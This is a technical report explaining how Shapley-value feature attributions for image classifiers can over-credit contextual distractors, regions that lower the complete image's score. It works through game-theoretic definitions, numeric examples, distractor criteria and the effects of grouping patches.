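# How averaging-based attributions such as Shapley values can over-credit contextual distractors in image models

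## How Shapley values assign credit to parts of an image

An image classifier takes a picture and returns a score for each of a fixed list of classes, but the scores alone do not show which parts of the picture produced them. Feature attribution methods try to show this by assigning a number, the credit, to every part of the input. For images, people usually view the credits as a heatmap laid over the picture. Shapley values are among the most widely used rules for computing credits. They come from cooperative game theory, which studies how a group should divide what its members earn together. Lloyd Shapley set out the rule in a 1953 paper, *A value for n-person games*, which Cambridge University Press reissued online in 2009. Machine-learning researchers adopted the rule by treating the parts of an input as the members of the group.

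The Shapley value of an image region is a weighted mean of the changes the region makes to the model's score under many different maskings of the rest of the image. Nagarajan, Yamauchi and Kera (2026) argue in *Seeing Through Distractions* that this mean can give too much credit to a region that lowers the score of the complete image.

### One image as a cooperative game

A cooperative game consists of a set of players, N, and a value function, v, which gives a number v(S) for every subset S of the players, called a coalition. To turn a photograph into a game, Nagarajan and colleagues cut it into a grid of square patches and make each patch a player. A coalition is then a set of patches that stay visible. The researchers cover all the other patches with a fixed baseline, run the classifier on the result, and use the score of one chosen class as v(S). In their experiments on natural photographs,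 the grid is 7 by 7, which makes 49 players, and the baseline is the average colour of ImageNet, a large public collection of labelled photographs. The chosen class stays the same for every coalition, even where the classifier would label the masked picture as something else.

In this report, the score is the logit, the raw number that the classifier computes for a class before converting its scores into probabilities. *Learning to Estimate Shapley Values with Vision Transformers* (Covert, Kim and Lee, 2022) uses the probability instead, and *Identifying Important Group of Pixels using Interactions* (Sumiyasu, Kawamoto and Kera, 2024) uses the logarithm of the odds. The choice can change the sign of a region's effect, because the probability of one class depends on the logits of all classes. Suppose a two-class model gives a picture logits of 5 for cat and 3 for dog, so that the probability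 of cat is 88 per cent. If a region changes the logits to 4.5 and 1, it lowers the cat logit but raises the cat probability to 97 per cent.

Game theory by convention sets the value of the empty coalition, v(∅), to zero, but a model's logit for a completely masked image is rarely zero. Subtracting v(∅) from every v(S) corrects this. *ShapBPT* (Rashid, Amparore and colleagues, 2026) points out that this shift is always possible and does not change the differences between coalitions.

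Shapley values are one of many ways to summarise such a game. *Feature Removal Is a Unifying Principle for Model Explanation Methods* (2020) describes 26 explanation methods with one scheme: the analyst removes features, records the model's behaviour and summarises the results as a score for each feature. The methods differ in how they remove a feature. The game above does so by painting patches over with a fixed colour. Sumiyasu and colleagues point out that the colour can introduce a new feature into the picture, so part of a measured effect may come from the added colour.

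### The formula

The context for a patch i is a coalition S of other patches that are already visible. The marginal contribution of i to S is v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S), the change in the logit when i also becomes visible. A patch has one marginal contribution for every possible context, and its Shapley value is a weighted average of them.

Shapley (1967), in *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics*, describes the weights through a random process. Players arrive one at a time in random order, with all orders equally likely, and each receives credit for its marginal contribution to the players already there. A player's value is its expected credit. For an image, this means uncovering the patches one at a time, recording the change in the logit at each step, and averaging each patch's changes over all n! orders of the n patches.

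Many orders put patch i into the same context. The patches of S can arrive before it in |S|! different sequences and the remaining patches can follow it in (n − |S| − 1)! sequences, which gives the usual form of the formula:

$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\bigr]$$

A random order is equally likely to put patch i first, second or in any other position, so the number of patches already visible is equally likely to be 0, 1, 2 and so on up to n − 1. Sorting the contexts by size therefore gives an equivalent expression:

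$$\phi_i=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=0}^{n-1}\Bigl(\text{average of } v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S) \text{ over all contexts } S \text{ of size } k\Bigr)$$

Shapley's own example shows the equal weights clearly. A landlord owns a cornfield and n − 1 peasants work it. The field yields f(l) with the landlord and l peasants, and nothing without the landlord. If the landlord arrives in position k, k − 1 peasants are already there, so the landlord contributes f(k − 1). The landlord's value is the plain mean of these contributions over the n positions.

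The Shapley value gives every coalition size the same total weight, so individual coalitions can have very different weights. In an image of 64 patches, a given patch can join exactly one coalition of 0 other patches and exactly one of 63, and each of these has a weight of 1/64. The roughly 9 × 10¹⁷ coalitions of 31 other patches together have a total weight of 1/64. Other rules distribute weight over sizes differently, such as the Banzhaf value, which weights every coalition equally.

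### A worked example with three patches

Suppose a photograph of a cat is divided into three patches: the animal, the background and a corner. The following invented logits for the class "cat" define the game.

| Visible patches | Logit v(S) |
|---|---|
| none | 0 |
| animal | 8 |
| background | 5 |
| corner | 0 |
| animal, background | 9 |
| animal, corner | 10 |
| background, corner | 5 |
| all three | 8 |

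Three patches can arrive in six orders. Each row below shows how much each patch adds at the moment it becomes visible.

| Order of arrival | Animal | Background | Corner |
|---|---|---|---|
| animal, background, corner | 8 | 1 | −1 |
| animal, corner, background | 8 | −2 | 2 |
| background, animal, corner | 4 | 5 | −1 |
| background, corner, animal | 3 | 5 | 0 |
| corner, animal, background | 10 | −2 | 0 |
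| corner, background, animal | 3 | 5 | 0 |
| Average (Shapley value) | 6 | 2 | 0 |

Averaging by context size gives the same result. The background adds 5 when nothing else is visible. When one other patch is visible, the background adds 1 if that patch is the animal and 5 if it is the corner, for an average of 3. When both are visible, it subtracts 2. The mean of 5, 3 and −2 is 2.

### The four axioms

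The argument for using this particular average is that only the Shapley value has all four properties that *Shap-CAM* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2022) states for image models.

- Efficiency: the credits of all patches add up to v(N) − v(∅), the logit of the complete picture minus the logit of the fully masked one.
- Symmetry: two patches that make the same difference to every coalition receive the same credit.
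- Null player: a patch that makes no difference to any coalition receives zero.
- Linearity: if one value function is a weighted sum of two others, its credits are the same weighted sum of theirs. A heatmap for "cat logit minus dog logit" is thus the cat heatmap minus the dog heatmap.

Shapley's 1953 paper has three axioms, because one covers both efficiency and null players. A part can have zero credit without being a null player. In the example, the corner changes the logit in several contexts, but its credit is 0 because its gains and losses happen to cancel.

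Efficiency has the most influence on a heatmap. It fixes the total credit that the map divides among the patches, and changing the baseline changes that total. For a given baseline, giving one patch less credit means giving the others more. If the background in the example received −2, its effect on the complete picture, the animal and the corner would have to share 10 instead of 6.

Crediting each patch with its effect on the complete picture violates efficiency. The effects are 3 for the animal, −2 for the background and −1 for the corner, which add up to 0 instead of the picture's logit of 8. Averaging each patch's effect over contexts corrects the sum, but none of the four axioms requires a patch that lowers the complete picture's score to receive negative credit.

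### Estimating the values by sampling

Three patches have eight coalitions, but the 64 patches of an 8 by 8 grid have 2⁶⁴, or about 1.8 × 10¹⁹. A computer that could classify a million masked pictures per second would need more than half a million years to classify them all. Vision transformers, networks that read an image as a sequence of patches, typically use 196, as in the models that Covert, Kim and Lee study. There is no shortcut for computing the exact values for classifiers in general.

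Researchers therefore estimate the values, most simply by permutation sampling. They uncover the patches of a fully masked image in a random order and record the change in the logit at each step. One pass gives a marginal contribution for every patch. In an experiment on an 8 by 8 grid, Nagarajan and colleagues drew 100 orders per image, which gave 6,400 changes, and averaged the 100 changes for each patch.

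The estimate satisfies the efficiency property exactly, however few orders one samples, because the steps within each order add up to v(N) − v(∅). Each patch's credit still has a standard error, equal to the standard deviation of its marginal contributions divided by the square root of the number of orders. For the background patch in the example, the standard deviation is about 3.2 logit units, so 100 orders would give a standard error of about 0.3. A patch whose contribution is sometimes positive and sometimes negative needs more samples than one that always adds roughly the same amount. On a grid of 64 patches, a given patch arrives last in only about one order out of 64, so 100 orders contain on average one or two measurements of its effect when all the other patches are present.

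Other shortcuts restrict the coalitions. Rashid and colleagues arrange the pixels in a hierarchy of nested regions and form contexts only from blocks of that hierarchy, with a limit of 100 to 1,000 model evaluations. They call the result a Shapley value, but strictly it is an Owen value, a related quantity for players grouped into teams in advance. Two heatmaps that are both labeled as Shapley values may therefore be computed from quite different sets of contexts.

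### A region as one player

A fire, a flag or an area of snow usually covers several grid cells, and there are two ways to compute credit for such a region. One is to add up the Shapley values of its patches. The other is to treat the whole region D as a single player, so that its patches all appear together, and apply the Shapley formula to D and the m patches outside it. The formula then gives each context size from 0 to m a weight of 1/(m + 1).

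Adding up the credits of a region's patches generally gives a different result from treating the region as one player. In the three-patch example, the background and the corner have credits of 2 and 0, which sum to 2. As one player, they add 5 if they come before the animal and 0 if they come after it, an average of 2.5. *Grouped Feature Importance and Combined Features Effect Plot* (2021) traces such differences to interactions that involve several features inside and outside the group. The Shapley value splits the joint effect of three patches into thirds. If two of the three belong to the region, the sum over patches includes two thirds of that effect, but the region as a single player receives only half. In *groupShapley*, Jullum, Redelmeier and Aas (2021) sort all features into groups and treat each group as a player. They prove that the two calculations agree when the model is a sum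 of separate functions, one for each group, and the groups are statistically independent, but neither condition holds for an image classifier.

Counting two players as one can reverse the sign of their combined Shapley value. In *Rethinking Least-Core Computation in Contextual-Distractor Games*, Kera, Yamauchi and Nagarajan (2026) construct a game with four useful players, who add 6, 8, 12 and 14 to any coalition, and a pair of players who add 5 each. A coalition earns a bonus of 60 if it contains all four useful players and neither member of the pair. The complete game is therefore worth 50, but would be worth 100 without the pair. Kera and colleagues report a Shapley value of +3 for each member of the pair, or +6 together. If the pair is treated as one player, its value is −2. It adds 10 when zero, one, two or three useful players are present and subtracts 50 when all four are, and the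 mean of these five contributions is −2. If the four useful players are also merged into one, only the first and last of these cases remain, and the pair's value falls to −20.

Each member individually has a positive value because neither lowers the score once the other is present. The bonus is already lost by then, so the member added second still contributes its 5, even in the complete game.

Any report of a region's Shapley credit therefore needs to say how it was computed. Nagarajan and colleagues compute it differently across experiments. For natural photographs, they sum the values of the patches in the region. In their main experiment with an artificial red marker, they average the values of the patches the marker covers, and in a further test on context sizes, they treat the whole marker as one player.

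The mixed signs in the three-patch example do not come from grouping patches, because the background there is a single patch. Its credit is +2, yet painting it over in the complete picture would raise the cat logit from 8 to 10. The credit is still a correct average of the patch's marginal contributions, which are positive in some contexts and negative in others.

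## What a contextual distractor is

The background in the three-patch example is a contextual distractor, Nagarajan and colleagues' term for a region that lowers the score of the complete picture. The definition does not depend on the region's Shapley value.

### Harm in the complete image

Take one image and one class. Let D be a patch, or a group of patches that counts as one player, and let C be the rest of the image. For a number γ > 0, D is a γ-contextual distractor if

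$$v(N)-v(C)\le-\gamma$$

The left side is the full-image effect of D, which is the logit of the complete image minus the logit of the image with D painted over. In the three-patch example, the background has an effect of −2, so it is a γ-contextual distractor for every γ up to 2. The corner has an effect of −1, so it qualifies for every γ up to 1. The animal never qualifies because its effect is positive.

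Nagarajan and colleagues set no minimum for γ, so any drop in the logit, however small, makes a region a contextual distractor for some γ. Values of γ also aren't comparable across networks, because doubling all of a network's logits doubles the effect of every region without changing any predicted label.

The definition places no condition on contexts smaller than C, so a contextual distractor may raise the score when little else is visible, or lower it in every context. Elsewhere in computer vision, "context" usually means an object's surroundings. *Lost in Context* (Adhikari, Kumar and colleagues, 2024), for example, defines it as information that is not part of the object's appearance. A contextual distractor can also be part of the object.

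This test predates the term "contextual distractor". *Visualizing Deep Neural Network Decisions* (Zintgraf, Cohen and colleagues, 2017) builds on prediction difference analysis, a 2008 method that removes a feature from the complete input and compares the predictions with and without it. In the paper, a feature counts as evidence against a class if removing it raises the predicted probability of that class. The 2017 test differs from the 2026 definition in filling the removed region with sampled pixel values instead of one fixed colour, and in measuring the change in the class's log odds instead of its logit.

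### Two other criteria

Kera and colleagues use the same term with a weaker condition. For them, D is a γ-contextual distractor if it lowers the score by at least γ in at least one context, where a context is any set of patches outside D. They credit this definition to Nagarajan and colleagues, who introduced the notion in an ICML 2026 workshop paper. Kera and colleagues focus their own analysis on a much narrower case, in which D lowers the score by at least γ in every context whose score reaches some threshold and raises it in all other contexts.

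To select regions in natural photographs, Nagarajan and colleagues use a third criterion, sign reversal. They draw random contexts for each candidate region, with every context size equally likely. Contexts with logits below the 70th percentile count as weak, and the rest count as strong. A region passes if its mean marginal contribution is positive in weak contexts and negative in strong ones, and if its contribution has the expected sign in at least 60 per cent of the contexts in each group.

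A region that lowers the score of the complete image also lowers it in at least one context, because C is itself a context. A region that passes the sign-reversal test must also lower the score in at least one context. No other implication holds between the three criteria, as an invented example shows. Suppose an image consists of D and seven other patches, and the logit without D equals the number of other patches that are visible. The strong contexts are then those with five, six or seven visible patches. Suppose also that in each context D either adds 1 to the logit or subtracts 1 from it, and that γ is 1.

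| D subtracts 1 when the number of other visible patches is | Harm in the complete image | Harm in at least one context | Sign reversal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5, 6 or 7 | yes | yes | yes |
| any number | yes | yes | no |
| 7 | yes | yes | no |
| 5 or 6 | no | yes | yes |
| 0 | no | yes | no |

Harm in at least one context is a very weak requirement for a real photograph. If 40 patches lie outside the region, there are about a trillion contexts, and the region has to cause harm in only one of them. Most regions would probably qualify when γ is small.

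The fourth row matters for the study of natural photographs. If a region covers 5 of the 49 patches, only about one in 45 of the sampled contexts is the complete picture, so a region could pass the sign-reversal test and still raise the complete picture's score. The selection procedure has no condition to exclude such regions. Even for the stove photograph that Nagarajan and colleagues use as an illustration, the logit drop they show comes from a sampled strong context.

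The second row shows the opposite disagreement. A region that lowers the score in every context is a contextual distractor, but averaging does not hide its harm because every average of its marginal contributions is negative. Regions with sign reversal are the ones likely to have both a positive average and a harmful effect. Harm in the complete image is easier to check because it takes only two runs of the classifier, so it is reasonable to keep the name "contextual distractor" for that harm and treat sign reversal as an additional property.

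### One region, several classes

A region has a separate full-image effect for each class. In a controlled experiment, Nagarajan and colleagues trained a classifier on pictures of dogs, cats and birds after adding a red marker to all the dog pictures and 30 per cent of the cat pictures. This made the marker a cue for "dog", and it could act as a distractor for "cat" in the same network.

Suppose such a network is given a photograph of a cat. Without the marker, its logits are 9 for "cat" and 5 for "dog". With the marker, they are 8 for "cat" and 7 for "dog". The marker lowers the "cat" logit by 1 and raises the "dog" logit by 2. It is a contextual distractor for "cat", even though the network still labels the picture correctly.

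A region can also change the label without being a contextual distractor. If the marker left the cat logit at 9 and raised the dog logit from 5 to 10, the predicted label would change from "cat" to "dog". But the marker would not be a distractor for "cat", because it did not lower the cat logit.

The choice between logits and probabilities matters most here. In a photograph that a network correctly labels "cockatoo", Zintgraf and colleagues find that parts of the bird's body are evidence against "cockatoo". They think the network most likely treats these parts as evidence for "white wolf", its second choice. A higher logit for "white wolf" lowers the odds of "cockatoo" even if the "cockatoo" logit stays the same, so evidence against a class in their sense may not be a contextual distractor when measured by logits.

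Zintgraf and colleagues' elephant photograph shows the same difference. The network's three highest-scoring classes are all kinds of elephant. The heatmaps for these classes look alike when computed from the logits (the values before conversion to probabilities), but they differ when computed from the probabilities, most importantly at the ears. An ear could raise all three logits and still reduce the probability of two of the classes.

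### Shortcut, redundant, irrelevant and suppressor features

*Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) starts from the description of a shortcut as an unintended solution that still performs well on the training data. A well-known example is a classifier of wolves and huskies that responds to snow in the background. When the picture shows a wolf in the snow, the snow raises the wolf logit, so it is a shortcut feature but not a contextual distractor for "wolf". When the picture shows a husky in the snow, the snow may lower the husky logit, which makes it a contextual distractor for "husky". Nagarajan and colleagues present their definition as a formal account of shortcuts, but it covers only the pictures in which a shortcut lowers the logit of the explained class.

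A redundant feature adds nothing once enough other evidence is visible. The first few patches of a zebra's striped coat may raise the zebra logit a lot, but one more patch makes no difference when the rest of the coat is already visible. Like a contextual distractor, this patch can have a positive Shapley value even though removing it from the complete image would not lower the logit. Painting over a contextual distractor raises the logit, however, while painting over a redundant patch leaves it unchanged.

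An irrelevant background does not change the score in any context. The sky behind a camel is an example if the classifier does not respond to it. In practice, even such a sky can have a measured effect. Bhalla, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2023) point out in *Discriminative Feature Attributions* that masking the sky with a uniform colour may change a prediction drastically, because the classifier was not built for masked images.

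Suppressor variables are harder to separate from contextual distractors. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (Haufe, Wilming and colleagues, 2024) describes a suppressor as a feature that has no statistical association with the correct answer but improves predictions because it is related to an informative feature. Its examples of possible suppressors in images are lighting, weather and objects that partly cover the object of interest. *XAI-TRIS* (2023) gives the example of background areas that capture the general lighting. A shortcut feature, by contrast, is associated with the correct answer, so *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (2023) treats a watermark that occurs mainly with one class as a confounder, not a suppressor.

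A suppressor can meet the definition of a contextual distractor. For example, a classifier might recognise white objects by subtracting the wall's brightness from the object's. Brightness here is measured relative to an average room, and the object's own whiteness is 1. In a room brighter than average by 2, the object measures 3 and the wall 2, so the logit is 1. Painting over the wall with average brightness, 0, raises the logit to 3, so the wall has a full-image effect of −2 and is a contextual distractor. In a room darker than average by 2, the object measures −1 and the wall −2, so the logit is again 1. Painting over the wall now lowers the logit to −1, so the wall has an effect of +2.

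The wall makes the score more accurate in both rooms, even though it is a contextual distractor in one of them. So a region can have a negative full-image effect without misleading the classifier.

Martin and Haufe (2026) give a medical example of the same problem in *cc-Shapley*. A patient's blood glucose depends on whether the patient has diabetes and on how much the patient ate for breakfast. At a given glucose level, a large breakfast makes diabetes less likely because it already explains part of the reading. High carbohydrate intake therefore has negative Shapley values for diabetes, even though breakfast and diabetes are independent in the example. They add that other features have negative values because they actually make the outcome less likely, so the sign alone cannot identify a suppressor. They also note that definitions of "suppressor" in the literature partly contradict one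 another. They define suppressors by the causal structure of the data, and their definition allows a suppressor to be informative on its own.

### Earlier meanings of "distractor"

Earlier work on attribution uses the word "distractor" for something else. Kindermans, Schütt and colleagues (2017), in *Learning how to explain neural networks*, adopt it from a 2014 paper by Haufe and others. They split the input data into a signal, which carries information about the desired output, and a distractor, which carries none. Their example has two input features:

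$$x=\begin{pmatrix}1\\0\end{pmatrix}y+\begin{pmatrix}1\\1\end{pmatrix}\varepsilon$$

Here y is the quantity the model should recover, and ε is a random disturbance that enters both features equally. A linear model with weights 1 and −1 subtracts the second feature from the first, which removes ε and leaves exactly y. If each feature had its own independent noise instead, no choice of weights could cancel it.

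The classifier with the wall follows the same pattern. The room's lighting is the distractor in Kindermans and colleagues' sense, and the wall is the suppressor that lets the model cancel it. The lighting adds 2 to the score through the object and subtracts 2 through the wall, so its total effect is zero. But a contextual distractor has, by definition, a negative effect. It is also a region of one image, whereas a distractor in the older sense is a component of the data that can be spread over many features.

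Bhalla and colleagues use "distractor" for regions, but they classify regions by their information about the label. Their signal is the smallest part of an image that is as informative about the label as the whole image, and the distractor is the rest, which carries no information about the label. In pictures of cows and camels, the sky is a distractor. Sand is part of the signal if it mostly appears with camels, even though this correlation is spurious. Under the 2026 definition, a sky with no effect on the logit is not a contextual distractor, but sand behind a cow is one if it lowers the cow logit.

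### Hard cases

Suppose a photograph of a cat contains two red markers, and either marker alone is enough to lower the cat logit from 9 to 6. With both markers present, the logit is also 6. Painting over one marker changes nothing, so neither marker is a contextual distractor. The two markers together have an effect of 6 − 9 = −3, so the pair does qualify, as one would expect. It is counterintuitive that neither marker qualifies individually, since each lowers the logit by 3 when the other is absent. The criterion of Kera and colleagues counts each marker as a distractor because each lowers the score in at least one context. It also classifies each member of the harmful pair in their six-player game as a distractor, although adding either member to the other five players raises the score by 5.

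Treating D as a group solves the problem only if the analyst knows which patches to group. If a harmful object covers several grid cells, it may escape detection when the analyst removes one cell at a time, because the remaining cells have the same effect. Zintgraf and colleagues remove whole windows of neighbouring pixels partly for this reason. They were surprised that even single pixels had a measurable effect, but the signs were hard to interpret at that scale. Larger windows gave clearer results, though very large ones blurred the map.

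Grouping can also make a distractor disappear. In the three-patch example, the background lowers the logit of the complete picture by 2, and the corner lowers it by 1. Painting over both leaves only the animal, with a logit of 8, the same as that of the complete picture, so the pair is not a contextual distractor even though each patch is. Each patch raises the logit when only the animal is visible, and the harm comes from their combination. Which parts of an image count as contextual distractors therefore depends on how the image is divided.

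An object part that lowers the logit of its own class is also a contextual distractor. *A New Method to Visualize Deep Neural Networks* (Zintgraf, Cohen and Welling, 2016) gives a close example, using a photograph that the network GoogLeNet correctly labels "tabby cat". An ear is strong evidence for the class, but large parts of the cat's face are evidence against it, perhaps because the face looks more like another kind of cat's. In a photograph of a penguin, the head is evidence for the class in one network and against it in another. These results again concern odds, so the logits could behave differently.

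The definition depends only on the model's scores, not on what a region depicts, so even a cat's face can be a distractor in a picture of a cat, odd as that seems. For natural photographs, Nagarajan and colleagues also ask five annotators to assess each candidate feature, and keep it only if a majority decide that it is not part of the main object. This filter brings the selected regions closer to the everyday meaning of "distractor", but it is not part of the definition.

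A background that raises the score in every context, as water behind a duck may do, is never a contextual distractor for the explained class. This fits the word "distractor", since the water does not lower the score for "duck". But it means the definition leaves out a common reason to distrust a classifier, which is that it recognises the water instead of the bird.

Results reported by Adhikari and colleagues suggest that backgrounds often help. On photographs in nine broad classes, the network ResNet-50 labels 95.9 per cent of the original pictures correctly, 88.1 per cent when the background is black, 89.6 per cent when it comes from another picture of the same class, and 83.8 per cent when it comes from a random class. An unsuitable background can thus be worse than a black one, although accuracy figures cannot show whether it lowers the logit of the correct class or raises that of a competing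 class.

Finding a helpful but inappropriate background requires looking for positive effects outside the object. *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers* (2025) describes one such test, which removes tokens (the network's representations of image patches) one at a time to find those that matter for the prediction, then compares their positions with the object's location.

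## How averaging hides harm in the complete image

A contextual distractor lowers the score of the complete image, but its Shapley value can still be positive because it is an average over all contexts. Nagarajan and colleagues examine a natural photograph of a flagpole with a U.S. flag. In one sampled context, the visible patches outside the flag give a flagpole logit of 9.87, and adding the flag lowers it to 7.05. The Shapley values of the flag's patches still add up to 3.76.

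### The effect at each context size

Let the region D count as one player, with m patches outside it. For each context size j from 0 to m, let r_j be the mean marginal contribution of D over all contexts with j visible patches:

$$r_j=\frac{1}{\binom{m}{j}}\sum_{T\subseteq C,\;|T|=j}\bigl[v(T\cup D)-v(T)\bigr]$$

The first value, r_0, is the effect of D on a fully masked picture. The last value, r_m, comes from a single context, the whole rest of the image, so it is the full-image effect. The Shapley value gives each context size the same weight, so the region's credit is the plain mean of these values:

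$$\phi_D=\frac{r_0+r_1+\dots+r_m}{m+1}$$

The full-image effect therefore has a weight of only 1/(m + 1). For a region that covers 5 of 49 patches, m is 44 and the weight is 1/45. Suppose the region raises the logit by 0.5 on average at every size from 0 to 43, but lowers the logit of the full image by 10. Its credit is (44 × 0.5 − 10)/45, or about 0.27. The credit is positive whenever the drop in the full image is smaller than m times the average gain at the smaller sizes.

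Very different regions can have the same credit. The table gives invented values for four regions, each with four patches outside it.

| r₀ | r₁ | r₂ | r₃ | r₄ (full-image effect) | Shapley credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 | −1 | 1 |
| 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 | −5 | 1 |

Only the last two regions are contextual distractors, and nobody could pick them out from the credits.

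In their theoretical results, Nagarajan and colleagues assume that r_j never rises as j grows, which they call average marginal monotonicity. Under this assumption, the credit can't be lower than the full-image effect. Writing each r_j as r_m plus all the later drops shows by how much the credit exceeds it:

$$\phi_D-r_m=\frac{1}{m+1}\sum_{k=1}^{m}k\,(r_{k-1}-r_k)$$

A drop between sizes k − 1 and k counts k times because k context sizes come before it. A drop at the first step adds only 1/(m + 1) of its size to the difference, while a drop at the last step adds m/(m + 1), which is nearly all of it when m is large. Harm that appears only when the image is almost complete is therefore the easiest to miss. The background in the three-patch example has the values 5, 3 and −2, so its drops are 2 and 5. The difference is (1 × 2 + 2 × 5)/3 = 4, so its credit is +2 although its full-image effect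 is −2.

It is less certain how r_j behaves in real classifiers. Nagarajan and colleagues report a nearly linear decline in a region's effect, both for the artificial marker and in natural photographs. If r_j fell in a straight line, the credit would be the midpoint between r_0 and r_m, which is positive whenever the gain in the fully masked picture exceeds the loss in the complete one, regardless of m. But their plots show the effect against the logit of the context, not against the number of visible patches. For the marker, they drew contexts by including each of the other patches with probability one half. Almost all the sampled contexts therefore contain roughly half of the patches, and the decline in those plots mostly reflects differences between contexts of similar size. Their tests with unequal size weights support the assumption more directly, since the marker's credit falls as larger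 contexts receive more weight.

### A game with one rare, large loss

The six-player game of Kera and colleagues is an extreme case. On top of the fixed amounts its players add, a bonus of 60 applies only when all four useful players are present and both members of the harmful pair are absent.

Because the attribution is linear, we can compute the credits for the additions and for the bonus separately. For the additions, each player's credit is the amount it adds. These amounts sum to 50, the value of the complete game, so the credits for the bonus must sum to zero.

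The bonus appears during a random order of arrival only if all four useful players arrive before either member of the pair. There are 15 equally likely ways to place the pair among the six positions, and only one puts both members last. When this happens, the last useful player to arrive gains 60 and the first member of the pair to arrive loses 60.

- Each useful player arrives fourth in a quarter of these orders, which is 1/60 of all orders. Its average gain is 60/60 = 1.
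- Each member of the pair arrives fifth in half of these orders, which is 1/30 of all orders. Its average loss is 60/30 = 2.

| Player | Addition | Credit from the bonus | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|
| useful 1 | 6 | 1 | 7 |
| useful 2 | 8 | 1 | 9 |
| useful 3 | 12 | 1 | 13 |
| useful 4 | 14 | 1 | 15 |
| pair, first member | 5 | −2 | 3 |
| pair, second member | 5 | −2 | 3 |

Grouping one member's contexts by size gives the same credit. Its mean effects r_j at sizes 0 to 5 are 5, 5, 5, 5, −7 and 5, which average 3. At size 4, the member adds 5 in four of the five contexts. In the fifth, which consists of the four useful players, it destroys the bonus and lowers the score by 55, so the mean for that size is −7. Averaging dilutes this harm first over the five contexts of size 4 and then over the six sizes, which gives the harmful context a weight of 1/30.

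A single member does not satisfy average marginal monotonicity, because its values rise from −7 to 5 at the last step. The pair satisfies it when treated as one player, because its effect changes only once, dropping at the last step.

The pair lowers the complete score from 100 to 50, and the credits must add up to 50. Without the pair, the useful players would share the bonus equally and have credits of 21, 23, 27 and 29. With it, each has 14 less. The Shapley values therefore put the loss on the useful players and give the pair a total credit of +6. On a heatmap, the animal would look paler and the distractor would still look mildly helpful. The least-core allocations that Kera and colleagues list for this game all give the pair a total of −20.

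### Cutting the same region into more patches

The pair's credit falls from +6 to −2 when its two members count as one player. A finer grid has the opposite effect. The following extension of the game is not from the paper. Suppose the harmful region consists of k patches that each add 10/k, and any one of them is enough to cancel the bonus.

The region loses 60 only in orders where all four useful players arrive before every one of its patches. This happens in one of the $\binom{4+k}{4}$ equally likely arrangements, so the total credit of the region is

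$$10-\frac{60}{\binom{4+k}{4}}$$

| Patches in the region | Share of orders in which the region loses the bonus | Total credit of the region |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/5 | −2 |
| 2 | 1/15 | 6 |
| 4 | 1/70 | 9.14 |
| 8 | 1/495 | 9.88 |

In every row, the region lowers the complete image's score from 100 to 50, and only the grid differs. As the number of patches grows, the region's credit approaches 10, which is what it would receive if it did no harm.

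Dividing the rest of the image more finely also raises the region's credit. Suppose eight useful patches replace the four useful players, and the bonus requires all eight. A region that counts as one player then arrives last in only 1/9 of the orders. Its credit is 10 − 60/9, or about 3.3, although its full-image effect is still −50.

The same counting works for any image. In the sum of the Shapley values of a region's $d$ patches on a grid of $n$, the score of the image without the region has a weight of only $1/\binom{n}{d}$. For 5 patches out of 49, that is 1 in 1,906,884. If the region counts as one player, the weight is 1/45. *Faithful Group Shapley Value* (Lee, Tang and colleagues, 2025) analyses such sums for groups of training examples and finds that the largest terms come from coalitions that contain about the same fraction of the group as of all the players. Comparing the whole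 region with none of it has almost no influence on the sum.

The sum can still reflect the harm, because the harm may also appear in coalitions that contain only part of the region. Whether it does depends on how the patches cause the harm together. The next table, also an extension, compares three versions of the game. In all three, the whole region adds 10 and cancels the bonus of 60.

| How the region cancels the bonus | One player | Two patches | Four patches |
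|---|---|---|---|
| any one patch cancels all of it | −2 | 6 | 9.14 |
| each patch cancels an equal share | −2 | −2 | −2 |
| only all the patches together cancel it | −2 | −10 | −20 |

When each patch cancels its own share, it does so in every order where the four useful players arrive before it, which is one fifth of all orders regardless of the number of other patches. When all the patches are necessary, the last player to arrive completes the harmful combination and is assigned the loss of 60. A region with more patches contains the last player to arrive more often, so its credit falls.

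*Quotient Semivalues for False-Name-Resistant Data Attribution* (2026) describes a similar effect for gains. Two providers of training data create value only together, so each receives half. If one provider splits its data between two identities, and the value now requires all three identities, each receives a third and that provider's total rises to two thirds.

*The Shapley Group Value* (Flores, Molina and Tejada, 2014) restates a condition due to Segal that explains the change from +6 to −2. Merging two players lowers their credit if their complementarity, which is the effect of adding both minus the sum of their separate effects, increases as outside players join. In the six-player game, the pair's complementarity is zero until all four useful players are present. Each member alone would then lower the score by 55, for a sum of −110, but both together lower it by only 50 because the bonus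 can be lost only once. Their complementarity is therefore 60, even though both players are harmful.

### Other ways to credit a group

Lee and colleagues argue for the sum over members. They prove that it is the only rule that satisfies group versions of the usual Shapley axioms and gives a group the same credit however the other players are grouped. This is a good reason to use the sum in a data market, where a company could otherwise increase its payment by splitting into subsidiaries. The individual data points in a data market are fixed in advance, but in a photograph the analyst chooses the patches, and the sum over patches can change a lot between a coarse grid and a fine one.

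Kępczyński and Skibski (2025), in *Sequential Elimination and Union Shapley Value for Group Assessment in Coalitional Games*, object to both common methods because adding up credits ignores how the members depend on one another and merging the members ignores interactions inside the group. They propose removing the members one at a time and adding up the credit each has when it is removed, and they prove that the order of removal does not matter. In the six-player game, the first member has a credit of 3. Once it is gone, the other is the only harmful player left and has a credit of 5 − 60/5 = −7. The total is −4, which has the right sign because the duplicate that could cause the same harm is gone by the second step.

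Even a rule designed for groups may not give a harmful group negative credit. Zheng, Deng and Zhang (2025), in *Towards Attributions of Input Variables in a Coalition*, break a model's output down into interactions, which are joint effects of particular sets of inputs. A group's credit then includes only the interactions that involve all of its members. Suppose we describe the six-player game using only interactions that require every member of a set. The bonus contributes +60 for the four useful players and −60 for each set of those four plus one member of the pair. This subtracts the bonus twice when both members are present, so the set of all six players gets a correction of +60. That correction is the only interaction containing the whole pair, and the pair's share of it is two sixths, or +20. The method also allows interactions that require only one member of a set, and using those could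 give a different number.

### How extreme the game is

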